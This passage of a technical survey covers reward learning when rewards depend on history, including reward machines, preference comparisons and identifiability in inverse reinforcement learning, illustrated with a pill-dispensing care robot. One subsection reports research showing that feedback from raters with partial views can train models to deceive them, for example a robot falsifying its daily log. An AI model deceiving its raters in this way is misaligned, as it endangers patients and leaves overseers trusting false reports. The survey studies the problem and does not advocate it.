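The other demands on the teacher are harder for a person to meet. REMAP attaches outputs to nodes, so the pill rule takes four of them: one for "due" and three for "done", with outputs of +1, −10 and 0. With three possible outputs, that means up to six checks of the whole machine. The teacher can check on random sequences instead, but the kth check then needs at least

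(1/ε)(ln(1/d) + k ln 2)

sequences, where ε is the acceptable error rate and d is the acceptable chance of exceeding it. With both at 5%, six checks could require the caregiver to work through 654 sequences for a rule that fits in one sentence.

In Hsiung and colleagues' method, the teacher compares sequences by the reward at their last step, whereas Christiano and colleagues' formula compares total rewards. For example, suppose one sequence covers a day up to the morning pill, and another continues the same day through an evening without a pill. Their last rewards are +1 and 0, so the teacher has to prefer the shorter sequence, although a caregiver would probably call them equally good because the patient took one pill in both. A single contradictory answer can also leave the solver with no solution, whereas the Bradley–Terry model allows for some contradictions. Hsiung and colleagues leave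 inconsistent teachers for future work.

### Comparisons supplied by an automaton

Alinejad, Velasquez and colleagues (2025), in *RLAF*, reverse the direction. They start with an automaton for the task and use it to compare trajectories in place of a person. In the simpler version, a trajectory's score is

w_s × (subgoals completed in order) − w_d × (distance to the next subgoal)

where w_s is much larger than w_d. The scores serve only to rank trajectories. A reward model then learns from the rankings, and its input is the product of the original state and the automaton's node, so its reward is Markov there.

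With this method, the designer doesn't have to choose a reward for each arrow of the automaton. In a simulated warehouse and a task with a car on hilly ground, it learned more efficiently than both reward machines with simple hand-set rewards and a method based on temporal logic. In four grid worlds, it was either the most efficient or competitive.

The method learns nothing about what a person wants, because the automaton already contains the task. It also suits tasks that consist of reaching subgoals. The score has no penalty for doing something once too often. A second pill would not lower the number of subgoals completed, so the designer would need a different score for the pill rule.

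Alinejad and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is nearly optimal, but they assume that the learned total reward is close to the true total on most trajectories. Rankings alone do not guarantee this, since many sets of total rewards would rank the trajectories in the same order.

### When the state is a transcript

A reward that depends on a language model's whole text is Markov if the state is all the text so far. *A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF* (Kausik, Mutti and colleagues, 2024) uses this state to describe a person reading a language model's output. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the general name for the method that Christiano and colleagues used.) The action is the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The reward can depend on anything in the text, such as an instruction at the start or a question the assistant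 has already asked.

Suppose a care assistant works by text message, and the transcript includes a message that the patient took a pill at 8:00. The reward model can then score a reminder to take a pill differently depending on whether the reminder comes before or after that message.

This only works for events in the transcript. It doesn't cover a pill from the night nurse that nobody mentions, or an earlier conversation that the system doesn't load.

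A language model can read only a limited amount of text at a time, so during long tasks a system may drop or summarise older messages. If the assistant can no longer see the 8:00 message, it is in the same position as the pill robot. What it learns then depends on what the reward model reads.

If the reward model still reads the full transcript, the reward is correct but arrives too late to guide the assistant's choice. The assistant may still learn to check a medication record first, if it has access to one. If the reward model reads only the shortened text, the reward becomes an average that changes with the training data, as it did for the pill robot.

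A summary can prevent this if it keeps whatever later rewards depend on. "The patient took today's pill at 8:00" is enough, but "we discussed the patient's medication" is not. A summariser told only to keep the important points may leave out the pill, because the instruction doesn't specify that it will matter in the evening.

### The rater's state of mind

Even a complete transcript doesn't show a person's state of mind. In Kausik and colleagues' model, the person has an internal state u, such as frustration or growing confidence in an argument, which depends on the whole interaction so far. The person's satisfaction at step h is r_h(s_h, u_h, a_h). The agent never observes u or r. It receives only feedback that depends on r, such as a thumbs up or a preference between two responses, possibly at several points in the interaction. A reward machine is a special case in which u is the machine's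 current node.

Kausik and colleagues prove that a learner restricted to policies without memory can fall short of the best policy by a fixed average amount per episode however long it trains, even if its policy can depend on the time. Treating the full history as the state avoids this but can require exponentially many states. One of their algorithms avoids part of this growth in states by learning how the world changes separately from how the person reacts. The world's next state still depends only on its current state and the action, so the agent can learn how the world changes without tracking histories. The amount of data it needs to learn the person's reactions depends on how complicated they can be.

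Feedback during a task can greatly reduce the number of tries an agent needs. In their example, an agent has to open a combination lock that clicks after each correct digit if all the earlier digits are also correct. With four digits and ten options for each, an agent that always hears the clicks needs at most 40 tries. Without clicks, it may need 10,000. The proof also covers clicks that are sometimes too faint to hear. Similarly, a care robot would usually learn more from a rating after each visit than from a single rating at the end of the patient's stay.

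When people give feedback as comparisons, an algorithm built to maximise that feedback will learn to pair a good policy with a terrible one, because that produces the clearest preference. A care robot that learned this way would keep giving overdoses as the bad option in its comparisons. Kausik and colleagues avoid this by choosing both policies from those that could still be the best, and picking the pair whose comparison is most uncertain.

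Their main guarantees assume that the history the agent observes fully determines the person's internal state. This assumption fails if a patient is in pain because of something that happened while the robot was away, or if a caregiver knows about the night nurse's pill and the robot doesn't.

### When the person sees less than the agent

The opposite problem arises when the agent knows about events that the rater can't see. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) proves that training a language model on feedback based on partial observations can lead it to deceive the people giving the feedback. The model may also learn to "overjustify", which roughly means doing the task less well in order to make a better impression.

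If a relative rates the care robot only by reading its daily log, the best-rated robot is one whose log shows exactly one pill a day, whatever it gave the patient. A better memory in the reward model would not remove the incentive to falsify the log. In small experiments in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, performance could improve when the learning method accounted for what the rater could not see. The mathematical analysis of that method assumes that the system has a correct model of what the rater believes about the events they missed.

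## What behaviour reveals about a reward once history counts

A nurse who gives a patient some pills and withholds others shows what they want for the patient, even if they never rate anything. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from such behaviour, but it can't fully determine the reward even when the reward is Markov. Allowing the reward to depend on history creates further difficulties.

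### One policy, many rewards

Ng and Russell noted in 2000 that any given policy is optimal under many rewards. A reward of zero everywhere, for example, makes every policy optimal. Amin and Singh distinguish differences in units from differences in substance. Adding a constant to a reward or multiplying it by a positive number changes only the units, and behaviour cannot reveal such a change. Two rewards that differ in substance may still make the same behaviour optimal in one environment, but an observer who can choose further environments can tell them apart.

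People who sometimes make mistakes reveal more, because the frequency of a mistake shows how much it costs them. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study a person who is noisily optimal. This person maximises discounted reward plus a bonus for acting randomly, and a temperature T sets the size of the bonus. Let V(s) be the value of state s to this person, including the bonus. The value of action a in s is

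Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)]

and the person takes it with probability

π(a | s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s)) / T)

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(s, a) = T log π(a | s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)]

Every reward that fits the policy therefore has this form, and every reward of this form fits the policy. To see the second part, suppose we pick any numbers for V and define r by the last formula, so that Q(s, a) = T log π(a | s) + V(s). The value of a state to a noisily optimal person is T log Σ_a exp(Q(s, a)/T), which equals V(s) because the probabilities add up to 1. When γ is below 1, only one function satisfies this equation, so the V we picked is the true value function for r.

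With n states and k actions, a reward consists of nk numbers. The policy gives only n(k − 1) independent numbers, since the probabilities in each state add up to 1. This leaves n numbers undetermined, one value of V for each state. Changing these values changes the reward by potential shaping, averaged over the possible next states.

For the pill rule with γ = 0.9, take a potential of 0 in the node "due" and −2 in "done":

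| Event | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| First pill of the day | +1 | −0.8 |
| Later visit without a pill | 0 | +0.2 |
| Second pill | −10 | −9.8 |
| Midnight after a day with a pill | 0 | +2 |

The patient benefits when taking the pill under the original reward, whereas under the shaped reward the pill is unpleasant and the benefit comes later. Valued from the morning, a morning pill is worth 1 under both rewards (−0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.81 × 2 = 1 under the shaped reward), and an evening pill is worth 0.9 under both.

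This ambiguity is harmless as long as nothing else changes. Over a whole run, the terms in V cancel on average except for the value of the starting state, which is the same for every policy. All the rewards that fit therefore rank policies in the same order.

### The count with memory in the state

The derivation works just as well on product states. If q is the node, the rewards that fit are

r(s, q, a) = T log π(a | s, q) + V(s, q) − γE[V(s′, q′)]

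Leaving out the node can reverse what an observer infers from the data. Suppose a nurse gives a pill at 99% of morning visits and always gives a missed pill that evening. An observer who records only the clock sees pills on 99% of mornings and 1% of evenings. The nurse's actions don't affect the clock, so V cancels, and the difference in reward between giving a pill and not giving one is T log(0.99/0.01) = 4.6T in the morning and −4.6T in the evening. The observer concludes that the patient dislikes evening pills. A robot that learned this reward would give no pill on any day when something prevented the morning delivery.

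With a full history h in place of the state, the formula becomes

r(h, a) = T log π(a | h) + V(h) − γE[V(h′)]

where h′ is h extended by one step. The table counts the numbers for a nurse who visits in the morning and evening and makes no choice at midnight. The last row is for a seven-day stay, with the value after discharge fixed at 0.

| What the reward may depend on, besides the action | Situations | Numbers in the reward | Numbers in the policy | Free numbers |
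|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Clock and node | 5 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Full history | 21,844 | 38,227 | 16,383 | 21,844 |

The free numbers in the last row affect only how a stay's total reward divides among its steps. Over a complete stay, all the terms in V cancel except the value at the start. An observer who knows the policy and T exactly can therefore work out how much better one complete stay is than another. The count is consistent with this, since 14 visits with two choices each allow 16,384 different stays, and comparing one stay with all the others takes 16,383 numbers.

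The practical difficulty is learning the policy. Cao and colleagues assume that the observer sees every state repeatedly and can estimate the policy by counting. But no history recurs within a stay, so in one stay the observer sees only 14 of the 16,383 decisions, once each. With the clock and node, the same 14 decisions provide evidence about only three probabilities.

### A reward for any behaviour

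Letting the reward depend on the full history also makes the model impossible to refute. Setting V to zero gives r(h, a) = T log π(a | h), which is highest for the action the person takes most often after h. If the person never acts randomly, an even simpler reward equals 1 for the action they take after h and 0 for any other. A nurse who gives two pills every Tuesday and none on other days is optimal for this reward.

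The construction needs a small correction if actions can affect how long a run lasts. If the nurse's policy is to discharge the patient on the third day, a reward of 1 per step gives the nurse a reason to delay the discharge. Giving the reward only while the entire history agrees with the policy removes that reason.

A Markov reward function can also reward each prescribed action, but only if the policy depends on the state alone. If a nurse's choices vary within one recorded state, the record is therefore missing something that affects those choices. When the state includes the full history, behaviour can't reveal such a gap.

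Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, use the same reward in a broader argument. They describe a person by a reward and a planner, which is the rule that turns the reward into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. For any policy and any reward, some planner connects the two. Three unhelpful pairs fit every policy:

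- The planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward pays 1 for whatever the policy does.
- The planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is the negative of that one.
- The planner ignores the reward and follows the policy, and the reward is zero.

Preferring simple explanations doesn't rule these out. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes it. A short program can turn any pair that fits the behaviour into any of the three above, so all three are close to the simplest pair that fits. Reversing both the reward and the planner also adds little length, so we can't use simplicity to tell what a nurse wants from its exact opposite. The proofs are about policies that depend on the state, but they also cover policies that depend on history, because the state can contain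 the whole history.

These results assume a programming language in which the conversions are short, which seems reasonable. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a realistic account of a person is much more complex than the unhelpful pairs. They support this with evidence about how complicated human biases are and how much people disagree about what is rational.

Cao and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming they know the planner. That assumption matters most when rewards may depend on history, because a bias and a history-dependent value can produce the same choices. The students who chose the longer cold-water trial may value a gentle ending, or they may want less pain and misremember how much each trial hurt. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs some assumptions about what counts as rational and can't get them from behaviour.

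Rohin Shah applied the same construction to a debate about advanced AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued that sufficiently optimised agents will appear coherent, meaning in practice that they appear to maximise expected utility. Shah replied that all behaviour maximises some utility function over histories. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* recounts an example in which even a creature that merely twitches maximises such a function. Coherence alone therefore doesn't show that an agent pursues goals in the ordinary sense.

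Critics have mostly accepted the mathematics. *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) concludes that Shah is broadly correct but that the issue is more complex than he suggests. *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed* says that the argument is technically sound but misses an important connection between coherence and goal-directed behaviour.

Another response is that training rewards outcomes, so it would remove a preference for arbitrary sequences of actions. Shah accepts such arguments, but they depend on how people build AI systems, not on coherence. One can also require utility to depend only on the current state of the world, with no record of past actions. In general, no such utility function fits the twitching creature. But if the state doesn't include whether a patient has taken today's pill, no such function fits a patient who wants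 one pill a day either.

### What a small memory rules out

A simple reward machine, whose rewards depend only on the node and the label, removes most of the freedom to shape.

Suppose the nurse visits 24 times a day. The clock and node together have 49 reachable states: two at midnight, one at the first visit, and two at each of the other 23. If the reward can differ between all of them, V has 49 free numbers. A simple reward machine for the pill rule has only six rewards, one for each combination of a node ("due" or "done") and a reading (midnight, pill or neither). Each reward must be the same at every hour when its combination occurs. Solving the equations that this imposes on V leaves three free numbers:

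- a constant added to every reward
- a constant added at every midnight, which comes whatever the nurse does
- a potential for "done" relative to "due", as in the shaped reward above

With two visits a day there are also three, and adding more visits never adds another.

The restriction also makes the model testable. The nurse's policy on the 24-visit schedule consists of 47 probabilities, but for a given T and γ a reward machine has only three adjustable numbers. Most sets of 47 probabilities fit no such machine, so the nurse's behaviour can now contradict the assumed rule.

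Cao and colleagues prove a similar result for rewards that depend on the state but not the action. For most policies, no such reward exists. If one exists and transitions are deterministic, behaviour determines it up to a constant exactly when all states are linked. Two states are linked if different actions in some third state can lead to them, or if a chain of such links connects them.

All this requires the observer to already know the right nodes and labels, but methods that infer reward machines from behaviour also have to find the nodes.

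### What comparisons identify

Asking people to compare runs can reveal more about their reward than watching them act. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) work out what remains unknown about the reward even with unlimited data of each kind, in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. In the table, "noisy" means the chance of a mistake follows the Bradley–Terry formula with a known amount of noise. The table leaves out steps that can never happen, since no data can reveal their rewards.

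| Data | What the data leave open |
|---|---|
| Noisily optimal behaviour | Potential shaping, and how an action's reward divides among its possible next states |
| Noisy comparisons of whole runs | Shaping with the same potential in every starting state |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments of any length | Nothing |
| Error-free comparisons of gambles over whole runs | The same shaping as for whole runs, and the scale of the reward |
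| Error-free comparisons of whole runs | At least as much as for gambles |

Fragments are so informative because a rater can compare a single step with nothing. With the original pill reward, a rater prefers the step with the first pill to nothing 73% of the time. With the shaped reward, which gives that step −0.8, the rater prefers it 31% of the time. Comparisons of whole days can't be used to distinguish the two rewards, because each day has the same discounted total under both.

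This result applies to the pill rule only if the fragment shows whether a pill is due. It also assumes that a person can put a value on an isolated step, but someone who cares about how a whole day unfolds may not value a single step consistently.

Noisy comparisons reveal more than perfect ones, because the error rate shows the size of a preference as well as its direction. Suppose a caregiver never errs and always prefers one pill to none and none to two. If a first pill scores +1, these answers fit a score of −10 for a second pill, but they also fit −1.5. When there is a 20% chance that the patient has already had a pill, delivering one has an expected score of −1.2 in the first case and +0.5 in the second. Skalse and colleagues note that error-free comparisons can be insufficient for finding the best policy when outcomes are random, even in the environment where the data came from.

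One response is to choose the action with the smallest worst-case loss across all rewards that fit the data, as Lazzati and Metelli (2025) do in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. If the second pill scores somewhere between −10 and −1.5, delivering could score 1.2 less than the best choice, while staying away could score at most 0.5 less. A robot that has to do one or the other should stay away. The designer can also use the size of the remaining loss to decide whether to collect more data before using the robot.

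### When the environment changes

The way the total reward is split among steps and outcomes starts to matter when a robot uses the learned reward in a new setting. Suppose patients swallow 90% of the pills that the nurse hands them and leave the other 10% on the tray. If a swallowed pill scores 1 and a pill left on the tray scores 0, handing over a pill is worth 0.9 on average. It is also worth 0.9 if a swallowed pill scores 0 and a pill left on the tray scores 9, so the nurse would behave identically under both rewards.

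Now the hospital buys a cup that raises the share of pills swallowed to 99%. Using the new cup is worth 0.99 under the correct reward but only 0.09 under the wrong one. A robot with the wrong reward would keep using the old cup so that patients abandon more pills.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem can be arbitrarily severe. If an action's transition probabilities differ between the two environments, then for any number, some reward function fits the old behaviour and gives the action that expected reward in the new environment. The proof relies on rewards that depend on the next state, as many reward-machine rewards do. Comparisons of runs avoid this ambiguity because the rater sees which outcome occurred.

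Changing the discount factor causes problems even if the transitions stay the same. The next table shows the value of a pill, calculated from the morning, under the original and shaped rewards above. The shaping used γ = 0.9.

| Robot's discount factor | Original: morning pill | Original: evening pill | Shaped: morning pill | Shaped: evening pill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
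| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | −0.68 | −0.08 |

Under the original reward, the robot always delivers in the morning. Under the shaped reward, it waits until evening when γ is 0.5 and never delivers when γ is 0.2.

The same sensitivity can help an observer. Cao and colleagues prove that an observer can identify a reward up to a constant by watching two people who share it but have different discount factors or environments, if the two cases differ enough. But if rewards may depend on the full history, that history can include which ward the nurse works in. A separate reward for each ward would then fit the data perfectly, so the observer has to assume that the reward is the same across wards.

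### When the model of the person is wrong

So far we have assumed that the observer knows how the person turns rewards into actions. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) studies how wrong the observer's model of this can be before the learned reward becomes misleading. A common model of noisy choice, even when wrong, still yields a reward with the right optimal policies if the person takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often. A model that assumes perfect choices tolerates no error. None of the standard models tolerates a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities, except in trivial cases. These results also assume that the observer and the person use the same states, so they don't cover an observer who has left out the pill.

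People often don't discount future rewards by a constant factor γ per step. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2025) give the example of someone who weights a reward t steps away by 1/(1 + t). The rewards are −1 for buying a gym membership, −16 for exercising and 30 for enjoying the results. Before buying, the full plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it is better than going home, which is worth 0. After buying, exercising and then enjoying the results is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better.

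This person's behaviour depends on how they handle the conflict. They may stick to the original plan and exercise. They may fail to foresee their change of mind, buy the membership and then go home. Or they may foresee it and decide not to buy the membership.

An observer who sees someone buy a gym membership and go home could also explain this by a Markov reward for owning memberships, or by a history-dependent reward under which exercise loses its appeal after the purchase. Even knowing exactly how the person discounts the future isn't enough to plan for them with an ordinary discount factor γ. Skalse and Abate prove that, in almost any environment with runs of limited length, every reward has an alternative that produces the same behaviour but has different optimal policies under γ, unless the person's discount over the first step equals γ.

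Steinhardt and Evans show how such an error develops. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task and puts it off until the last day. After six days, a model that assumes exponential discounting assigns a very high probability to her not caring about the task, while a model that allows for hyperbolic discounting never does.

### Snapshots and long records

Steinhardt and Evans also point out that most data on behaviour are brief observations of many people, which reveal much less than following one person. In their example, a candidate's support rises by two points between polls. Perhaps 2% of voters switched to the candidate, or 6% switched to the candidate and 4% switched away.

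For a history-dependent reward, this lost information is the part that matters. Imagine three wards in which patients take a pill at half of all morning visits and half of all evening visits:

| Ward | What each patient does | Average score per day |
|---|---|---|
| A | Takes exactly one pill, half of them in the morning and half in the evening | 1 |
| B | Takes a pill at each visit with probability 1/2 | −1.75 |
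| C | Half take two pills and half take none | −4.5 |

Single visits look the same in all three wards, however many the observer records, but following each patient for one day is enough to tell the wards apart. More generally, each record has to cover the whole period the rule depends on. If a blood test is useful only ten steps after a pill, a ten-step record is too short to contain both events.

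Steinhardt and Evans warn that even online services that follow individuals for years have systematic gaps in their records. A service may log a student reading course notes every day but not the exam the student was reading for. A robot's log of one patient has the same kind of gap if it omits pills that a night nurse gives.

Even a complete record of behaviour may be only weak evidence about the reward. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who does a boring task for 99 days to reach a goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of the days correctly, so a small error elsewhere in the correct model could make the wrong one look better. Similarly, because the nurse usually gives the pill in the morning, a model that uses only the clock predicts 99% of evening visits correctly. Adding the node improves this by one percentage point, but it changes what the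 robot does every time the patient misses a morning pill.

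## Recovering reward machines from behaviour alone, 2018 to 2026

In the last section, we mostly assumed that the nodes of the reward machine were known. But someone watching a nurse at work can see the visits and pills and can't see the nodes or scores. Since 2018, researchers have developed methods that also infer the nodes from behaviour, and the later methods need less information to start with.

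### Tasks that a run either completes or fails

In 2018, Marcell Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues inferred the simplest kind of task, one graded only as success or failure, from an expert's demonstrations alone. In their main example, a robot must reach a recharging station while avoiding lava and water. If it gets wet, it can dry off with a towel before recharging. The robot's position doesn't show whether it is wet, so the task depends on history. Topper, Velasquez and Atia reuse this example in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (2024).

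Demonstrations typically supply only positive examples, as *Reward Machine Inference for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) points out. If a patient takes exactly one pill a day for a week, that fits the rules "exactly one pill a day", "at most one pill a day" and "anything is allowed". One way to choose between the rules is to calculate how often random behaviour would satisfy each. If a nurse tossed a coin at each of two daily visits to decide whether to give a pill, the week would satisfy the three rules with probabilities of 0.8%, 13% and 100% respectively. A week of exactly one pill a day is therefore good evidence for the strictest rule.

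Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues' method must determine, for every pair of candidate rules, whether one is stricter than the other. They searched 930 candidates, or about 432,000 pairs. Topper and colleagues had millions of candidates even in small grid worlds, and estimated that comparing trillions of pairs would take weeks or months.

In 2020, Farzan Memarian and colleagues added a teacher who answers questions about which sequences of subgoals complete the task. Their learner uses the answers to build an automaton with Angluin's L* algorithm, then infers a reward on the product of the environment and the automaton. They also found that ordinary IRL does poorly on such tasks and often returns no reward. Topper and colleagues object that the teacher's answers implicitly contain reward information. A caregiver who says that two pills in one day would be wrong does tell the learner something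 it would otherwise have to infer from behaviour.

### Graded rewards from demonstrations

A yes-or-no task can't express that strong coffee is better than weak coffee, or that an overdose is worse than a missed pill. Topper and colleagues infer reward machines with graded rewards without a teacher. They give the learner the labels, the transition probabilities, the number of nodes and the possible reward values.

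The search is still large. A machine for the pill rule assigns one of two next nodes and one of three rewards to each of the six combinations of node and reading, so there are (2 × 3)⁶ = 46,656 candidates.

To score a candidate, the method runs the recorded labels through it, which gives a node for every decision the expert made. It then computes the value Q of each action in the product MDP and assumes that the expert chose action a with probability proportional to exp(αQ). A high α means that the expert rarely makes mistakes. The search is a form of simulated annealing:

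1. Start with a random machine.
2. Make a new machine by redrawing each arrow's destination and reward with a small probability, changing at least one of them.
3. Move to the new machine if it explains the behaviour better. If it is worse, move to it anyway with some probability, which falls as the search goes on.
4. After a fixed number of steps, return the best machine found.

Early versions changed one entry at a time and got stuck, because escaping a poor machine often takes several changes at once.

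Topper and colleagues tested the method on three grid worlds. In each, they ran the search three times, kept the machine with the highest score, and trained an agent on its rewards.

| Task | Nodes | Demonstrations | Expert's average reward | Agent's average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recharge without touching lava or while wet | 3 | 1,000 runs of 25 steps | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Bring coffee without breaking decorations | 3 | 100 runs of 100 steps | 0.55 | 0.68 |
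| The same, with weak coffee worth 1 and strong coffee worth 2 | 4 | 300 runs of 100 steps | 1.37 | 2.0 |

The agent could do better than the expert because the expert sometimes made mistakes, while the agent fully optimised the reward it had inferred. But these scores don't show that the method found the right machines, since many machines share the same optimal policy.

Knowing the possible reward values makes the problem much easier. It rules out the shaped pill reward in the last section, because −0.8 isn't one of them. But a machine that also gives +1 at every midnight still fits the behaviour perfectly. Topper and colleagues handle such cases with a prior that gives each reward a 3/4 chance of being zero. With three possible values, the machine without the midnight bonus is 36 times as likely under this prior.

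### Histories that must end in different nodes

*Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) requires an upper limit on the number of nodes, but not the exact number or the reward values. However, its main theorem assumes that the observer knows the person's policy exactly, meaning how likely the person is to take each action given each state and each possible sequence of labels. The person is noisily optimal and chooses actions based on the state and the node, but the observer never sees the node.

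Every state in this setting has one label, so the pill rule needs separate states for the moments when the patient takes a pill. Let the states be midnight, morning visit, morning pill, evening visit and evening pill. The label n marks midnight, p marks either pill, and o marks either visit. Two histories can then end at the same evening visit:

- After n, o, p, o, the patient has had a pill that morning, and the nurse almost always withholds another.
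- After n, o, o, the patient has had no pill, and the nurse usually gives one.

The nurse's choice depends only on the state and the node. The state is the same in both cases and the behaviour differs, so the node must differ. The reverse doesn't hold, because a person may behave the same way in two different nodes. The method therefore learns only from differences in behaviour:

1. Collect all pairs of histories, up to some length, that lead to different behaviour in the same state.
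2. Create a true-or-false variable for each possible arrow, such as "p leads from node 1 to node 2".
3. Require exactly one arrow for each node and label, and require the two histories in every pair to end in different nodes.
4. Run a standard satisfiability solver, starting with one node and adding another whenever no machine fits.
5. Once the arrows are known, use ordinary IRL on the product MDP to find rewards that depend only on the node and the label.

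For the pill rule, a one-node machine fails because both histories would end in the same node. With two nodes there are 64 possible sets of arrows, and 8 of them meet every requirement. Some of the 8 are odd, such as the four in which each visit switches the machine to its other node and the pill arrows compensate.

An optional assumption, that repeating a label never moves the machine again, removes the odd ones and leaves two sets of arrows for the pill rule. These differ only in the node where the machine starts, and that difference disappears at the first midnight. The assumption would be wrong for a patient who is allowed two pills a day, because the second p would have to lead to a new node.

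How long do the histories have to be? Suppose we run the person's true machine and a candidate side by side. At each step, the environment is in one of |S| states, and each machine is in one of at most u_max nodes. There are therefore at most

|S| × u_max²

combinations. A longer history must pass through some combination twice, and cutting out the loop between the two visits gives a shorter history that ends in the same combination. So if a pair of long histories contradicts the candidate, a pair of short ones does too, and nothing beyond this length can rule out another machine. For the pill rule, the limit is 5 × 2² = 20 labels.

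Shehab and colleagues call two reward machines policy-equivalent if their noisily optimal policies produce the same observable behaviour in a given environment. Many machines that give different rewards are policy-equivalent, including those that differ by potential shaping. The theorem guarantees recovery of a machine that is policy-equivalent to the person's, and the method finds one with as few nodes as possible.

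In their tests, much shorter histories were usually enough:

| Task | States | Nodes allowed | Length guaranteed to be enough | Length used | Machine structures that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol four rooms in order | 16 | 4 | 256 | 6 | 6, all renamings of the true one |
| The same, with a hallway between the rooms | 9 | 4 | 144 | 9 | Only renamings |
| Stack blocks in three arrangements in order | 60 | 3 | 540 | 9 | 2, both renamings |
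| Stack blocks in two arrangements in order, avoiding a bad one | 60 | 4 | 960 | 8 | Over 1,000 |

The patrol machine has six versions because the starting node is fixed and the other three can swap names in six ways. The hallway requires longer histories because its label comes between those of the rooms. In the patrol task, the assumption about repeated labels cut the number of pairs from 168,341 to 7,264.

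### What the smaller machine loses

In the task with a bad arrangement, once the robot has made the two arrangements in order, it earns 1 at every step from then on. If it passes through the bad arrangement first, it earns 0.2 once and then nothing. After either outcome, its actions no longer affect its reward, so a noisily optimal robot acts at random. The observer sees the same random behaviour after success and failure, so no pair of histories requires separate nodes for the two outcomes. As a result, more than 1,000 structures with four nodes fit the observed behaviour.

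With a limit of three nodes, only one structure fits, apart from renaming the nodes, and it uses the same node for success and failure. It can still explain the behaviour because, at the discount factor of 0.9 used in the tests, a reward of 1 at every step forever is worth 10. The machine can therefore give a reward of 10 once on success, 0.2 for the bad arrangement, and nothing afterwards.

But the smaller machine doesn't record whether the robot succeeded. Suppose engineers later let the robot clear the table and start again, which it should do only if it has failed. If the blocks are in the same positions after a success as after a failure, the state of the product MDP is also the same, so the robot has to behave the same way in both cases.

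A care robot could lose important information in the same way. Suppose one pill is the daily dose and two is an overdose. A nurse gives no more pills that day in either case, so if the record covers only the giving of pills, the smallest machine that fits it has no separate node for an overdose. A robot using that machine could not tell when to call a doctor.

### From a known policy to a finite record

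Nobody knows a nurse's exact policy, so Shehab and colleagues also extend the method to finite sets of demonstrations. They estimate how often the person takes each action after each history, and use confidence bounds to decide which histories lead to different behaviour. Some of these decisions will be wrong, so they use a solver that can violate some requirements by incurring a penalty, rather than one that must satisfy them all.

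With 1,000 simulated demonstrations of the three-arrangement task, each 20 steps long, 24 structures fit the data. With 5,000, 4 fit, and with a million, only the true structure fit, under either of its two possible namings.

More data helped less in the task with the bad arrangement, where four structures fit 1,000 demonstrations and four still fit a million. Two of the four were the same wrong machine with its nodes named differently. This machine stays in the same node after the bad arrangement, as if the robot could still succeed. Ruling it out would take enough runs in which the robot makes the first arrangement, passes through the bad one and then returns to the first. The robot rarely does this because it acts at random after the bad arrangement.

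The nurse in the last section, who misses 1% of morning pills and gives the missed ones in the evening, poses a similar problem. A 30-day record has a 74% chance of containing no missed morning pill. The observer would then see the nurse withhold a pill every evening, and could not tell from any two histories that a second node is needed.

Shehab and colleagues also apply the method to a simulated robot arm and to records of real mice exploring a maze. The mice visited few of the possible states and tried few of the possible actions, so about 92% of the estimated action probabilities were zero. A noisily optimal agent takes every action with a probability above zero, so the researchers raised the lowest values to 0.05 before inferring rewards. How bad an untried action appears therefore depends on this chosen value, not on the mice's behaviour. Because the true reward machine of a mouse is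 unknown, the test can show that the method runs on real data but not that its answer is correct.

### Without labels

All these methods need someone to decide which events matter and label them. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) removes this requirement. The observer knows only the environment's states, its transition probabilities, and how the person acts after each sequence of states. The solver chooses a label for every state as well as the arrows between nodes. A length of |S| × u_max² is still sufficient, by the same argument.

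The method recovered the correct machine and labels for the patrol task from histories of up to nine states. It found 36 solutions that differ only in naming, since there are six ways to name the nodes and six ways to name the labels. It also solved a warehouse task in which a robot goes back and forth between a pickup point and a drop-off point while avoiding a danger zone, giving each of these three kinds of location its own label and all other squares one shared label.

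Shehab and colleagues describe this as the first method to learn both labels and a reward machine from states alone. According to *Reward Machine Inference for Robotic Manipulation*, Baert, Leroux and Simoens had slightly earlier learned labels together with a temporal-logic formula for the task, but their approach was hard to apply to continuous states.

The method requires an enormous number of comparisons. In the patrol task, histories of up to nine states produced about 414 million pairs that had to end in different nodes. Storing them took almost 25 gigabytes, and the solver received only a random sample.

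They therefore developed an active version that chooses which histories to look at. It starts with a set of machines that fit some short histories, then looks for pairs of longer histories that about half of the machines put in the same node. If the person behaves differently after the two histories, the machines that put them in the same node must be wrong. If the person behaves the same way, the comparison rules out no machines.

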